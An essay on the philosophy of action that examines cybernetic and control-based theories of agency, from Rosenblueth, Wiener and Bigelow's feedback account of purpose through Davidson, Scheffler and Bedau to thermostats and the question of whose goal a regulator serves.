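# Purpose, Guidance and Control Without Experience: Cybernetic and Control-Based Accounts of Agency

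## The question: can something act without experiencing anything?

A person's arm can go up without the person raising it, as when somebody tickles a sleeper. The philosophy of action tries to say how this differs from raising an arm. It usually starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's question, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), of what is left over if one subtracts the arm's going up from the raising of the arm. On a common reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* sets out, Wittgenstein is asking for some further factor that the raising has and the sleeper's movement lacks. Other philosophers doubt that an action divides into a movement plus something extra.

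One natural candidate for the extra factor is experience, since raising an arm usually feels like something to the person who does it. Cybernetic and control-based theories focus instead on how the movement is regulated. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow analysed purpose as negative feedback, in which a system measures the gap between its present state and a goal state and uses the measurement to reduce the gap. In 1978 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt emphasised an agent's guidance of a movement while it is under way. More recently, Joshua Shepherd has based a theory of action on control, and Wayne Wu has based one on the selection of one response from several possible ones. None of these definitions includes experience, so if one of them is right, something could act without feeling anything. The obvious worry is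 that the definitions fit any device that homes in on a target, and that intentional agency is something else.

### Three senses of agency

The word "agent" is much older than these theories, and its meaning is broader. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, its earliest known use in English was in a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where it meant a force capable of acting on matter. Ordinary usage is still almost as broad. Alvarez and Hyman observe in *Agents and Their Actions* that the word covers oxygen, which rusts iron, as well as beavers, which build dams. If every cause is an agent, then a thing can obviously act without experiencing anything. The question is interesting only for three narrower senses of the word.

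Goal-tracking is behaviour that reliably moves towards an end state, whether or not any agent is acting. For example, bone marrow makes more red cells when the blood carries too little oxygen, and slows down once the supply recovers. Nobody would call this something the person does.

By contrast, when a ball flies at a woman's head and she ducks, the action is attributable to her as a whole agent, even if she formed no plan to duck. *On Action and Integration* (2025) reproduces John Hyman's list of other unplanned movements in the same class: shifting one's posture to keep one's balance, talking in one's sleep, scowling, and crying out in pain. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of a person's fingers working a candy wrapper loose without the person noticing.

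Intentional action, such as phoning a friend or knitting a sweater, is narrower still. It is what an agent does to carry out an intention or a comparable plan.

A criterion may succeed for one of these and fail for the next. The criterion that a thing acts whenever its behaviour corrects itself towards a target may work as a definition of goal-tracking, but it fails as a definition of what a person does, because it counts the production of blood cells as something she does. "Doing something for a reason" is too narrow, since it fits the phone call well enough but excludes the duck. In *Agency*, Pacherie (2026) makes the related complaint that philosophers have taken human intentional action as their model case, which makes it hard to give a positive account of anything simpler.

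Researchers also disagree about what the simpler cases require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a proposal by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) for "minimal agency". A minimal agent is a unified thing, distinguishable from its surroundings, that regulates its exchanges with them in line with some goal and sustains itself through metabolism. Bacteria qualify, even though they have no mental picture of a goal. Artificial systems do not qualify, however well they track a target, because they have no metabolism. So a machine might pass a test for goal-tracking but fail this one, and neither test depends on experience.

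### Davidson's causal account

Most later theories of action build on or argue with the work of the American philosopher Donald Davidson. His *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), a collection of papers going back to 1963, begins with what it is to act for a reason. The agent must have a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind, such as a desire, an urge, a sense of duty or a passing fancy, and must believe that the action in question is of that kind. Davidson calls this pair a primary reason, and his central claim is that the primary reason causes the action.

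The argument that reasons are causes depends on what "because" means when we say that someone acted because of a reason. Suppose Larry wants a haircut and believes he can get one from Gus the Barber. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either pair of desire and belief would make a trip to Gus sensible, but Larry goes for the haircut. Davidson holds that the haircut is his actual reason because that pair caused the trip and the other did not. Anyone who denies that reasons are causes must explain the difference another way, a demand philosophers now call Davidson's Challenge. Some have tried to meet it with claims about what the person would have done in other circumstances. On this approach, Mary ate the asparagus for her health if she would have eaten it even had it tasted bad and would have left it had it been unhealthy. The main dispute is whether such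 facts can hold without underlying causes, and causalists say they cannot.

In the second part of the account, Davidson distinguishes an action from its descriptions. A man comes home, flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. It is intentional under the description "flipping the switch" and unintentional under "alerting the prowler". For Davidson, an event is an action if it is intentional under some description.

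A man spilling his coffee illustrates the test. If he tips out his cup knowing that it holds coffee, he spills the coffee intentionally. If he thinks it holds tea, he does not spill the coffee intentionally, but the same event is intentional as an emptying of the cup, so it is still his action. Similarly, an officer who sinks the *Bismarck* believing it to be the *Tirpitz* has acted. But if somebody jiggles the man's hand, the spill is not intentional under any description, and he has not acted, although it is still correct English to say that he spilled the coffee.

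Davidson at first denied that an intention is a separate state of mind. He thought that saying James went to church with the intention of pleasing his mother only redescribed his going by giving the reason for it. By 1978, as Ferrero recounts in *Intention*, Davidson had come to see intentions as separate states. The usual argument for them comes from Michael Bratman. A person may want clean teeth and know that this takes a visit to the dentist, but still not set out until he intends to go. In what philosophers now call the standard story, a desire and a belief cause an intention, which causes the movement.

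On this account, whether a movement counts as an action depends on what caused it. But an intention can produce the intended result by a fluke (deviant causation), so the account must add that the causing happens "in the right way", a condition Davidson despaired of spelling out. Ferrero also points out that the early account offers little about the time between a reason and its effect. It doesn't require the reason to keep guiding the movement, and theories of guidance and control are meant to fill that gap.

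A. I. Melden, a critic of causal theories, imagined a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn, and challenged causalists to find the event that causes the arm-raising, perhaps a particular feeling. Davidson replied that the driver's noticing his turn coming up is plainly such an event, though to call this awareness an experience, or even a feeling, was "no doubt exaggerated". Davidson's account thus requires a person to want, believe and notice things, but leaves open what these are like for the person, or whether they are like anything. Davidson did think that an agent must know what he is doing under some description, but this knowledge can be limited. A man pressing hard to make ten carbon copies may be making them intentionally without knowing that he is succeeding.

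The account is still not easy to satisfy. Davidson held that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires in the relevant sense, which rules out both cats and torpedoes. Daniel Dennett is far more lenient. He thinks it is appropriate to credit a thing with beliefs and desires if treating it as though it had them yields successful predictions. Most defenders of the standard story also require inner states that really represent the goal and the means. Much of the argument over machines is about this requirement, and a person could settle it either way without mentioning experience.

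### What "experience" covers

Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like for the subject to be in it. *Consciousness and Morality* (Shepherd and Levy, 2020) distinguishes this from three other uses of "consciousness". Access consciousness, a notion from the philosopher Ned Block, is the availability of information for a subject's thinking, reasoning, planning and control of action. Self-consciousness is, roughly, the capacity to think of oneself as oneself. Creature consciousness is being awake rather than asleep or knocked out.

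A toothache involves all of these at once, which is partly why people confuse them. The tooth hurts, and only this hurting is phenomenal consciousness. The sufferer can also use the information that something is wrong with her tooth to decide to call the dentist, she can think of herself as the person with the bad tooth, and she is awake.

The contrast between phenomenal and access consciousness matters most, because Block's definition of access consciousness already mentions the control of action. If "consciousness" means access, it is close to a truism that planned action needs consciousness, since a plan has to draw on information. The claim that action needs phenomenal consciousness is much stronger, and showing that a subject used some information does not establish it. It is a further question whether a living creature ever has access without experience or experience without access,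 and Shepherd and Levy call the two only "arguably" separate.

Brain scanning has already produced a dispute of this kind. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues asked patients diagnosed as vegetative to imagine playing tennis and to imagine visiting every room of their homes. One patient's scans were indistinguishable from those of healthy volunteers doing the same. Owen's team concluded that the patient was conscious, though Levy has doubted that such evidence outweighs the patients' complete outward unresponsiveness. The team's reasoning rested on a largely implicit premise, that following an instruction requires consciousness. Someone who explains action by regulation alone would want that premise defended. If following an instruction takes only the right sort of control, the scans show control, and a separate argument is needed to show that the patient experienced anything.

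Psychologists call the feeling of being in control the sense of agency. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes this feeling from the fact of who did what and from a person's judgement about that fact. It is one specific kind of experience, and it can be wrong. People sometimes feel that they did something they did not do, and sometimes do something without feeling responsible for the outcome. According to the comparator model, a leading explanation, the brain uses a copy of each motor command to predict the resulting sensations, then subtracts the actual sensations from the prediction. If nothing is left over, the movement feels like one's own, though it remains unclear how a result of zero could produce a positive feeling. A person who lacks this feeling about one movement may still see, hear and feel pain, so its absence is not evidence that they have lost phenomenal consciousness.

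### The person and the person's parts

The personal level concerns what is true of the whole agent, and the subpersonal level concerns what is true of the agent's parts and their processing. When a driver signals a turn, her signaling is a personal-level fact, while the firing of her motor neurons and the contraction of a muscle in her shoulder are subpersonal facts.

Frankfurt stated the problem of action as a contrast between what an agent does and what merely happens to him. *On Action and Integration* distinguishes two contrasts in this formulation, one between activity and passivity and one between activity and inactivity. When a drop of acid burns someone's skin, she is passive because something acts on her. When her marrow makes blood cells, nothing is acting on her, and she is merely inactive while a part of her works. A theory could fully explain the first contrast without explaining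 the second.

Hyman's answer to the second question is that a movement belongs to the whole human being when it results from her cognitive and motor systems working together in the service of the organism. This does not require intention. He compares the case to an institution, whose acts result from the combined work of its members without any single member being the "real" agent. The answer works well for ducking and heartbeats but has trouble with mental arithmetic, which is surely something a person does and seems to need no motor system. There is evidence that imagining a movement activates motor areas of the brain, but the activation may be a by-product of the thinking. *On Action and Integration* proposes replacing the motor system in Hyman's account with the brain's executive functions, which coordinate the other systems.

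A person who fiddles with a candy wrapper without noticing is still plausibly the one doing it, which counts against equating the personal level with the conscious and the subpersonal with the unconscious. Discovering a subpersonal regulator also doesn't show that nobody is acting. Even the most deliberate action depends on motor routines that run automatically in the service of the person's goals. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry on agency, these routines do not figure in the content of anything she thinks or intends. In each case, it must be shown that the regulation is the person's own, and the marrow example shows that a working regulator is not enough to establish this.

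### Two questions for every case

For a machine, an animal or a patient, we can ask what regulates the behaviour and whether anything essential to acting would be missing without experience.

Answering the first question requires identifying a mechanism and saying whether the regulation belongs to the whole system or to one component. The second question, whether experience is essential to acting, resembles Wittgenstein's question about what is left when the arm's movement is subtracted from the raising of an arm, but here experience is subtracted. A fair test removes only the phenomenal part and leaves the regulation and the information it uses unchanged. It must also specify what "acting" means, because experience might be unnecessary for goal-tracking but essential to intentional action. Real cases seldom isolate experience this cleanly. A patient who cannot report a stimulus may have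 lost the experience of it, or only the access that reporting requires.

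## The target-seeking torpedo: purpose as negative feedback

The cybernetic account of purpose grew out of a gunnery problem. A shell takes time to reach an aircraft, so the gunner has to aim at where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives. Wiener (1948) recalls in *Cybernetics* that by the start of the Second World War planes had become too fast for the older methods of aiming. He and Bigelow worked on a device that would calculate a plane's future position from its past course. A pilot under fire will zigzag, but his flight is still partly predictable, because too sharp a turn could make him black out or tear the plane apart, and under strain he is likely to fall back on his training. Most aiming systems also included a human gun-pointer, so the designers needed a mathematical description of him as well.

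The predictor was not a success, according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of negative feedback. His example is picking up a pencil. Hardly anyone knows which muscles this takes. A person wills to pick the pencil up, and each stage of the movement then reduces the amount by which it is not yet picked up. This requires the nervous system to receive a continuous report of how much remains to be done. Wiener adds that the report may be "conscious or unconscious", and that it comes more often from the muscles and joints than from the eyes. So he treated experience as optional in guiding a movement, though he said nothing similar about the decision to make it.

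### A classification of behaviour

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow study an object through its inputs, which are external events that alter it, and its outputs, which are changes it produces in its surroundings. They deliberately leave out how the object works inside. They define behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, and they divide this class step by step.

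Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and otherwise passive. A thrown object is passive because all its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird also counts as passive, because the energy it uses stays in the air around it.

Rosenblueth and colleagues call active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, which they define as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event. Other active behaviour is random. Roulette wheels are designed to be purposeless. A clock has a use and runs in an orderly way, but its hands are not moving towards a final condition. A gun is not purposeful in itself either, since someone can fire it at random. They call machines such as a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism intrinsically purposeful, because reaching a target is part of how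 they perform and not just a use that somebody makes of them. Whether the goal is then the machine's own is a separate question.

Purposeful behaviour may or may not involve feedback. Engineers call feedback positive when part of a device's output returns to it and adds to the original signal, as in some amplifiers. Rosenblueth and colleagues use "teleological" only for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. The torpedo's behaviour is teleological in this sense, but a frog's snap at a fly is not. The snap is probably over before a signal could travel from the frog's eye to its brain and on to its muscles, so the fly's movements after the snap begins can't alter it.

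Feedback behaviour can be predictive or non-predictive. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it without predicting its path. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be. This is first-order prediction, because the cat anticipates only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must also anticipate the stone's path. Shooting with a bow or a sling requires prediction of a still higher order. Prediction is limited by an animal's senses. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict, since it can smell how near the source is but not where the source is heading. Prediction also depends on how the nervous system is organised, and Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that humans may differ from other mammals partly in the order of prediction they can manage.

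The scheme applies to organisms and machines alike. It was also meant to answer an old objection to teleology, the explanation of things by their purposes. If a torpedo turns left in order to hit a ship, the hit seems to explain the turn, although the hit comes later and may never happen. On the feedback account, the torpedo turns because of a signal it is already receiving, so no later event has to cause an earlier one. Rosenblueth and colleagues go further and describe purposefulness as "quite independent of causality". Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, finds this unnecessarily radical and suggests they meant only that purpose belongs to the study of behaviour from the outside and causality to the study of inner workings.

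### How the loop behaves

Suppose a torpedo steered by negative feedback is 100 units off course, and each correction removes a fraction *k* of the current error. Each correction leaves 1 − *k* times the previous error, so after *n* corrections the error is 100 × (1 − *k*)ⁿ. With *k* = 1 the torpedo is on course after one correction, but other values of *k* give very different paths.

| Fraction corrected, *k* | Error after each correction, starting from 100 | Result |
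|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50, 25, 12.5 | Steady approach |
| 1.5 | −50, 25, −12.5 | Overshoots, but by less each time |
| 2.2 | −120, 144, −172.8 | Overshoots by more each time |

The error shrinks toward zero only if *k* is between 0 and 2. At exactly 2, the error alternates between 100 and −100 forever. Above 2, every correction is in the right direction but overshoots so far that the error grows.

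Delay has a similar effect. Suppose each correction responds to the error one step earlier, and the error has been 100 for a while. With *k* = 1, which was perfect before, the errors run 0, −100, −100, 0, 100, 100 and then repeat, because the torpedo corrects for the previous error instead of the current one. Wiener describes this in the steering engine of a ship. If the feedback is too abrupt for the delays in the system, the rudder overshoots one way and then further the other way, until the mechanism oscillates wildly, which engineers call hunting.

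Prediction helps a pursuer when the target moves. If the target shifts another 10 units away after each correction, and *k* is 0.5, the errors go 60, 40, 30, 25 and settle towards 20. In general, the pursuer ends up behind by the target's movement per step divided by *k*. An amoeba following a moving source would keep lagging in this way, but a cat can close the gap by adding the mouse's expected movement to its own correction.

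The bottom row of the table has a human counterpart. Some patients with disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, show no obvious movement problems at rest. But when they try to carry a glass of water to their mouth, their hand begins to swing, and the swings grow as the glass gets nearer, until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

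According to Wiener, he and Bigelow started from the theory and then asked Rosenblueth whether there was any illness in which a person reaching for a pencil overshoots and goes into uncontrollable oscillation. Rosenblueth answered at once that there was, and that it was called purpose tremor. Wiener also points to the opposite failure in tabes dorsalis, a form of syphilis of the nervous system. Patients lose much of the sense of where their limbs are, and they cannot pick up the pencil at all without sight or some other substitute.

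This is fairly good evidence that reaching depends on feedback, since the theory suggested a disorder that its engineering-minded inventors had not known about. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism because, as Nahas notes, Rosenblueth and Wiener themselves wrote in 1945 that different physical structures can turn the same input into the same output. It also doesn't show that purpose simply is feedback. The patient who spills the water still wants to drink it, so his purpose seems intact even though he can't regulate his movement.

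### Feedback and awareness in the 1943 paper

Rosenblueth and colleagues write that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back". This is hard to reconcile with their later classification of some purposeful behaviour, including the frog's, as having no feedback.

Nahas thinks they are using "feedback" loosely in the first statement. On this reading, every purposeful act needs a signal from the goal to start it, while teleological acts need signals that keep adjusting them. That fits the frog, which has to see the fly before it strikes. It fits less well with another of the paper's examples, a light-insensitive machine that someone has set to hit a luminous object. Whoever aimed the machine received a signal from the object, but the machine itself never does. One could count the person and the machine as one system, but then the machine alone is no more purposeful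 than the gun. A signal that only starts a movement also isn't negative feedback as the paper defines it, because no error controls the movement. The more natural conclusion is that feedback is one way of achieving a purpose and not a requirement for having one.

Rosenblueth and colleagues say that the concept of purpose is based on our awareness of voluntary activity. When we decide to drink, we select a purpose, and the muscles follow automatically. In their view, this is why physiologists had learned so little about voluntary movement by stimulating the brain's motor regions. The experimenter activates the output pathways without activating a purpose. Yet their definition of purposeful behaviour mentions only goals and final conditions, so a torpedo can satisfy it without any awareness.

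The two are compatible if awareness explains only how people got the concept. People presumably got the idea of heat from feeling hot, but a physicist's definition of heat doesn't mention feelings. Rosenblueth and colleagues seem to have meant something like this, since they insist that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact.

But the comparison with heat is imperfect, because a thermometer settles how hot something is, while the 1943 definition leaves it to an observer to say what behaviour "may be interpreted" as aiming at. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" itself concedes that the definition is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless". The person acting is in a different position from the observer. A woman walking to the kitchen for a glass of water does not watch herself walk and infer that water is the likely goal. So awareness may matter after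 all, by fixing which of several interpretations is correct. Access consciousness of her goal would be enough for that, even without phenomenal consciousness, and it would take a further argument to show that only a creature with experience could have access consciousness.

### The exchange with Richard Taylor

The American philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the paper in 1950, when Wiener's book had made cybernetics famous. Some of his complaints, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, are about definitions. If behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, then a still object with other things moving round it is behaving. He also objects that the definition of a goal depends on "correlation", which is itself undefined.

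A more damaging objection concerns a pendulum. Matthew Tugby's *Teleology* credits the objection to Taylor and the later philosopher Ernest Nagel. When a gust of wind disturbs the pendulum, it swings back and forth in shrinking arcs until it hangs at its lowest point again. With enough friction, its successive displacements could match the middle row of the table above, where *k* is 1.5. Few people would say that the pendulum has the purpose of hanging straight down, yet an observer who sees only the numbers can't tell it from a clumsy servomechanism, the engineers' term for a machine like the torpedo.

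Internally, the torpedo has one part that registers the error and another that acts on the reading, while the pendulum registers nothing and gravity pulls it back. The 1943 method excludes such facts about construction, but its classification still gives a reason to deny that the pendulum is purposeful. Under that classification, only active behaviour can be purposeful, and the pendulum's behaviour is passive because it supplies no energy of its own.

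Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in the same October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* with *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, remarking that he seemed to "emphatically object" to nearly everything in their earlier paper. As Nahas points out, they now extended purposeful behaviour to some passive cases, such as a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel. They could therefore no longer exclude a pendulum merely because it is passive. If a compass needle has a purpose in swinging back to north, it is hard to see why a pendulum has none in swinging back to its lowest point.

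Rosenblueth and Wiener could still say that purposefulness comes in degrees. According to *Teleology*, they held that a system can be more or less adaptable, and that an observer identifies its goal by testing. The observer changes the conditions, checks whether the behaviour changes so as to reach the supposed goal, and then tests again. A pendulum recovers from a push but could not find its way round an obstacle, so it would rank low on such a scale, well below the torpedo. This is a sensible way to measure goal-tracking, but it has a weakness as an account of agency, because no particular number of disturbances marks the point where something begins to act. Bone marrow also adjusts its output under a wide range of conditions, so it would presumably rank fairly high.

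*The Engineering of Purpose* also quotes a more direct argument from Rosenblueth and Wiener. They imagine a car following a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down, and ask what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if a mechanism with suitable sense organs were steering instead of a human driver. It makes very little difference if the analysis is meant to help the man avoid the car. But it may matter a lot to somebody who wants to know what the driver was trying to do, because a driver who meant only to frighten the man could have steered the same way up to the last second.

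In his rejoinder, Taylor granted that the reply had removed some of the difficulties. He said that the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had proposed virtually the same thesis in 1917, using thermostats and steam-engine governors as examples. (Nahas reports that Wiener had known Perry at Harvard.) Taylor still doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes, and he thought it plausible that any state in which a process happens to end could be called its goal.

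Taylor himself proposed explaining purposive behaviour by the agent's beliefs and desires, much as Davidson (1963) would later explain acting for a reason. These could be tacit. When a chair collapses under a man, we can say he believed it would hold him even if he had not thought about it, and Taylor said much the same of desires. He required the torpedo to have a belief and a desire before he would credit it with a purpose, but he did not require it to feel either, so the dispute was not really over experience.

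### The cat at the empty mousehole

The American philosopher Israel Scheffler took the problem of identifying goals further in a 1959 article and a 1963 book. In his example, a cat crouching in front of a mousehole is surely waiting for a mouse, even though, unknown to the cat, there is no mouse. This difficulty of the missing goal object directly challenges the 1943 definition, which describes a goal as a correlation with another object or event. There is no mouse for the cat to be correlated with or to receive a signal from.

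Theories that define a goal by what usually happens rely on a record of success, so they make no provision for goals that a system rarely or never reaches. Tugby (2024) explains this in *The property of goal-directedness* when setting out Scheffler's criticism. The British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite proposed a theory of roughly this kind, on which behaviour is goal-directed if it reaches the same outcome by various routes and under various conditions. Such a theory fits cats that crouch at mouseholes, which often catch mice, but not the torpedo with *k* = 2.2, which has no successes.

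If Braithwaite drops the demand for success, he faces Scheffler's other difficulty, multiple goals. The cat's crouch is equally consistent with its being after a mouse or a bird. The runaway torpedo is an even harder case. Its distance from the target grows from 100 to 120, 144 and then 172.8, which is also what we would expect of a machine built to move away from the target while switching sides at every step.

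The standard repair is to say that if a mouse had come out, the cat would have chased it, changing direction whenever the mouse did. Tugby thinks this is the best option for anyone who wants to explain goals by patterns of behaviour alone. The emphasis is on persistence, meaning that the system compensates for disturbances that would otherwise throw it off course. Frankfurt would later define purposive behaviour in a similar way. But Scheffler had already noticed that the cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream if one had appeared, even though it wasn't crouching there for cream.

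Tugby adds a case in which the test fails the other way round. Suppose the cat's owner would have offered it salmon just as the mouse came out, and the cat would have turned to the salmon. Then it is false that the cat would have caught the mouse, although it was waiting for a mouse. One can add "unless something interferes", but the test becomes trivial if interference means anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse. Tugby does not claim to have proved that no better version exists. He is inclined to treat goal-directedness as a real property of certain systems, one that explains what they would do and does not reduce to it. This may be right, but it means giving up the attempt to define purpose in other terms.

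Some philosophers have proposed a different answer, that every goal-directed system contains an internal representation of its goal, which settles what the goal is even if the system never reaches it. On this view, the cat is waiting for a mouse because something in the cat represents catching one. *The Things We Do* observes that the word "purpose", prominent in the title of the 1943 paper, appears in the index of Wiener's *Cybernetics* only under purpose tremor, and that it was still unclear how a control system could represent a purpose.

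This answer deals well with the missing goal object, since a representation can exist when the thing it represents does not, as when a map shows an island that was never there. It also distinguishes the runaway torpedo from a machine built to flee, if the torpedo stores a value for "on target" and compares its readings with it. But representing something is not enough to make it a goal, because a cat can represent a dog and run from it. The animal has to use the representation as the standard for correcting its behaviour, so the answer still needs something like negative feedback.

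However, Rosenblueth and colleagues could not adopt this view without abandoning their method, which leaves out internal structure. Tugby objects that very simple goal-directed systems do not seem to have representations in any literal sense.

The problem of multiple goals is harder to solve. A torpedo might have a microphone on each side and turn towards the louder sound until the two are equal, so that its internal standard is a difference of zero. If it homes in on a decoy that sounds like a ship's propellers, whether it has reached its goal depends on what the standard represents. It has missed if the standard represents a ship, and succeeded if the standard represents a source of noise, or merely a balance between two microphones. The loop works the same way under all three descriptions. A cat's behaviour gives us more evidence. If it pounces on a toy mouse, sniffs it and returns to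 the mouse hole, that is some reason to think it was after a mouse rather than any small moving thing. The torpedo makes no such second check. Its designers certainly had ships in mind, but that doesn't show that a ship is the torpedo's own goal.

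## The thermostat: whose goal is it?

A heating thermostat is simpler than a torpedo, and it is clearer what it homes in on. In an old-fashioned one, a strip of two metals curls as the air cools, because one metal shrinks more than the other. When the strip curls far enough, it touches a contact and switches the heater on. As the room warms, the strip uncurls and switches the heater off. Turning the dial moves the contact, so the strip reaches it at a different temperature. If someone sets the dial to 20°C, the room stays close to 20.

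Keeping a room at 20°C looks like a goal, though many things repeatedly return to the same state without aiming at it. If it is a goal, it might belong to the person who set the thermostat rather than to the thermostat itself.

### Settling and aiming

If someone flicks a marble lying at the bottom of a bowl, it rolls up the side, rolls back, and comes to rest where it started. Like the pendulum, this is awkward for Braithwaite's theory, which relies on a system reaching the same outcome by various routes. Philosophers call this property plasticity. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) illustrates it with an example from Gerd Sommerhoff. A rat that has learned its way through a maze to food will swim to the food if the experimenter floods the maze. The marble also reaches the same place from any side and any height, and it compensates for every push along the way.

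Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem. One could instead say that the marble has a goal to a very low degree, an option that *Teleology* takes seriously. Bedau replies that we would then attribute the wrong goals to faulty systems. Suppose a thermostat with a bent strip holds the room at 26°C when the dial is at 20. The room returns to 26 after every disturbance, so by this standard 26 is the goal and nothing is wrong with the thermostat. Bedau also rejects the idea that an equilibrium becomes a goal when people take an interest in it. There are probably organisms that nobody will ever discover, and they have goals too. And a person can care where a marble ends up without giving the marble a goal.

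Ernest Nagel proposed a structural condition. In a goal-directed system, he thought, the variables governing the behaviour must be independent, so that the value of one at a given moment leaves the others free. Near the bottom of a round bowl of radius *R*, a marble of mass *m* at a small distance *x* from the centre feels a restoring force of about −*mgx*/*R*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The distance and the laws of mechanics fix the force. But if someone disconnects a thermostat from its heater, any room temperature is compatible with the heater being on or off, because only the wiring connected the two. (Nagel's own example was the governor that regulates the speed of a steam engine.)

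It is hard to say exactly which variables have to be independent. Bedau tries several readings, and each either counts something without a goal as goal-directed or excludes something that has a goal.

| What the condition requires | Test case | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| At least two independent variables | A pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature | Passes, but has no goal |
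| At least two independent restoring forces | A pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath | Passes, but has no goal |
| Independent restoring forces that work in coordination | The kidneys and muscles that keep the blood's water content near 90% | Fails, but has a goal |
| Disturbing forces independent of restoring forces | Any regulator in working order, such as a thermostat that supplies more heat when more escapes | Fails, but has a goal |
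| The same, ignoring any balance that the system's own structure brings about | A marble in a bowl, which stops returning if someone breaks the bowl | Passes, but has no goal |

The bottom row is Nagel's revised version, under which the marble again counts as goal-directed. Making the causes more roundabout doesn't help either. Bedau imagines a pendulum hanging from a balloon by a rubber band, whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The system is very complicated, but it still has no goal.

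Bedau concludes that no fact about a system's internal workings will solve the problem. This seems too quick, because the conditions in the table concern only variables and forces, and none requires a part that holds a target. William Powers, an American physicist and engineer, built his feedback theory of human behaviour around such a part. He published the theory with two colleagues in 1960 and a book on it in 1973. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, explains that the error in a feedback loop comes from a comparator, which subtracts the sensor's reading from a reference signal for the desired state. In the old thermostat, the position of the contact is the reference, the curl of the strip is the reading, and the gap between them is the error.

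Suppose a room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside, and its heater gives out 3,000 watts. When it is 5°C outside, holding the room at 20°C takes 1,500 watts, so the heater runs half the time. At −5°C it runs five-sixths of the time. At −15°C it runs continuously, and the room still gets no warmer than 15°C. The contact has not moved, though, and the strip is still pressing against it. The thermostat's target therefore differs from the temperature at which the room settles. A marble caught on a crumb halfway down the bowl has no such separate target, because no part of the marble or the bowl registers that it has further to go.

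Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, also thinks that an inner representation of the endpoint, conscious or not, is the most likely common feature of the processes that people call goal-directed. If these processes turn out to have no common mechanism, he would conclude that people project goals onto nature, which psychologists have found they do from an early age.

A reference signal doesn't fully determine a system's goal, as the torpedo and the decoy showed. The thermostat with the bent strip has no error left to correct at 26°C, even though its dial reads 20, because the number on the dial isn't part of the loop. If someone holds a candle under a working thermostat, it lets the room go cold, because a control system regulates what it senses, which here is the temperature of a metal strip. To say that either thermostat has failed, we have to appeal to something outside the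 loop.

Powers noticed an important difference between machines and organisms. An operator sets the reference of a thermostat or a cruise control from outside, but nobody can set a human driver's reference this way. A passenger can ask her to slow down, and she may speed up to annoy him. In Powers's theory, higher control systems inside her set the references of lower ones. But an internal source is not enough to make a goal one's own, since a programmable thermostat lowers its own setting every night by following a schedule that somebody entered.

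### Whose goal is 20 degrees?

The obvious answer is that the goal is the householder's and that the thermostat derives its purpose only from the people who make and use it. *Perceiving Plants* similarly contrasts a water wheel, which has the goal of powering a mill but does not aim to maintain itself, with a plant, which does.

Bedau's own solution to the equilibrium problem also looks beyond the mechanism, but to benefits rather than intentions. He imagines a creature whose organ of balance works like a marble in a bowl, and people who use a marble in a bowl to test how stable a surface is. The marble moves exactly as before, but its return to the bottom now benefits someone, and it is part of a system with a goal. On this view, the thermostat's regulation is goal-directed because it benefits the household. It is less clear whether the regulation is still goal-directed if the thermostat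 goes on heating an abandoned house.

Derived purpose explains why the bent thermostat is faulty, since the householder wanted 20. But a machine can pursue something that nobody intended. *Teleology* reports that Rosenblueth and Wiener raised this possibility in 1950. A complex weapon might turn out to seek the wrong targets flexibly and persistently. The designer's wishes would not help anyone escape it. So what a machine's regulation is organised around seems to be a separate fact from what the machine is for, and derived purpose accounts only for the second.

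Selection-history accounts try to explain what a thing is for without relying on anybody's intentions. The American philosopher Larry Wright analysed a thing's function as an effect that explains why the thing is there. For example, animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping blood is the heart's function. In Ruth Millikan's related theory, a thing's proper function is whatever its predecessors did that led to their being copied. A factory keeps making a thermostat model because earlier ones kept rooms at the temperature on the dial, so a bent one fails at what it is supposed to do even if its owner never notices.

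Millikan's chameleon example shows how such a general history could yield a goal as specific as 20°C in this room tonight. The mechanism that colours a chameleon's skin has the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on. If it is sitting on a shade of brown that no ancestor ever met, the function of its present colouring is to match that brown. In the same way, a thermostat whose function is to keep the room at the temperature set on the dial acquires a more specific function each time somebody turns the dial.

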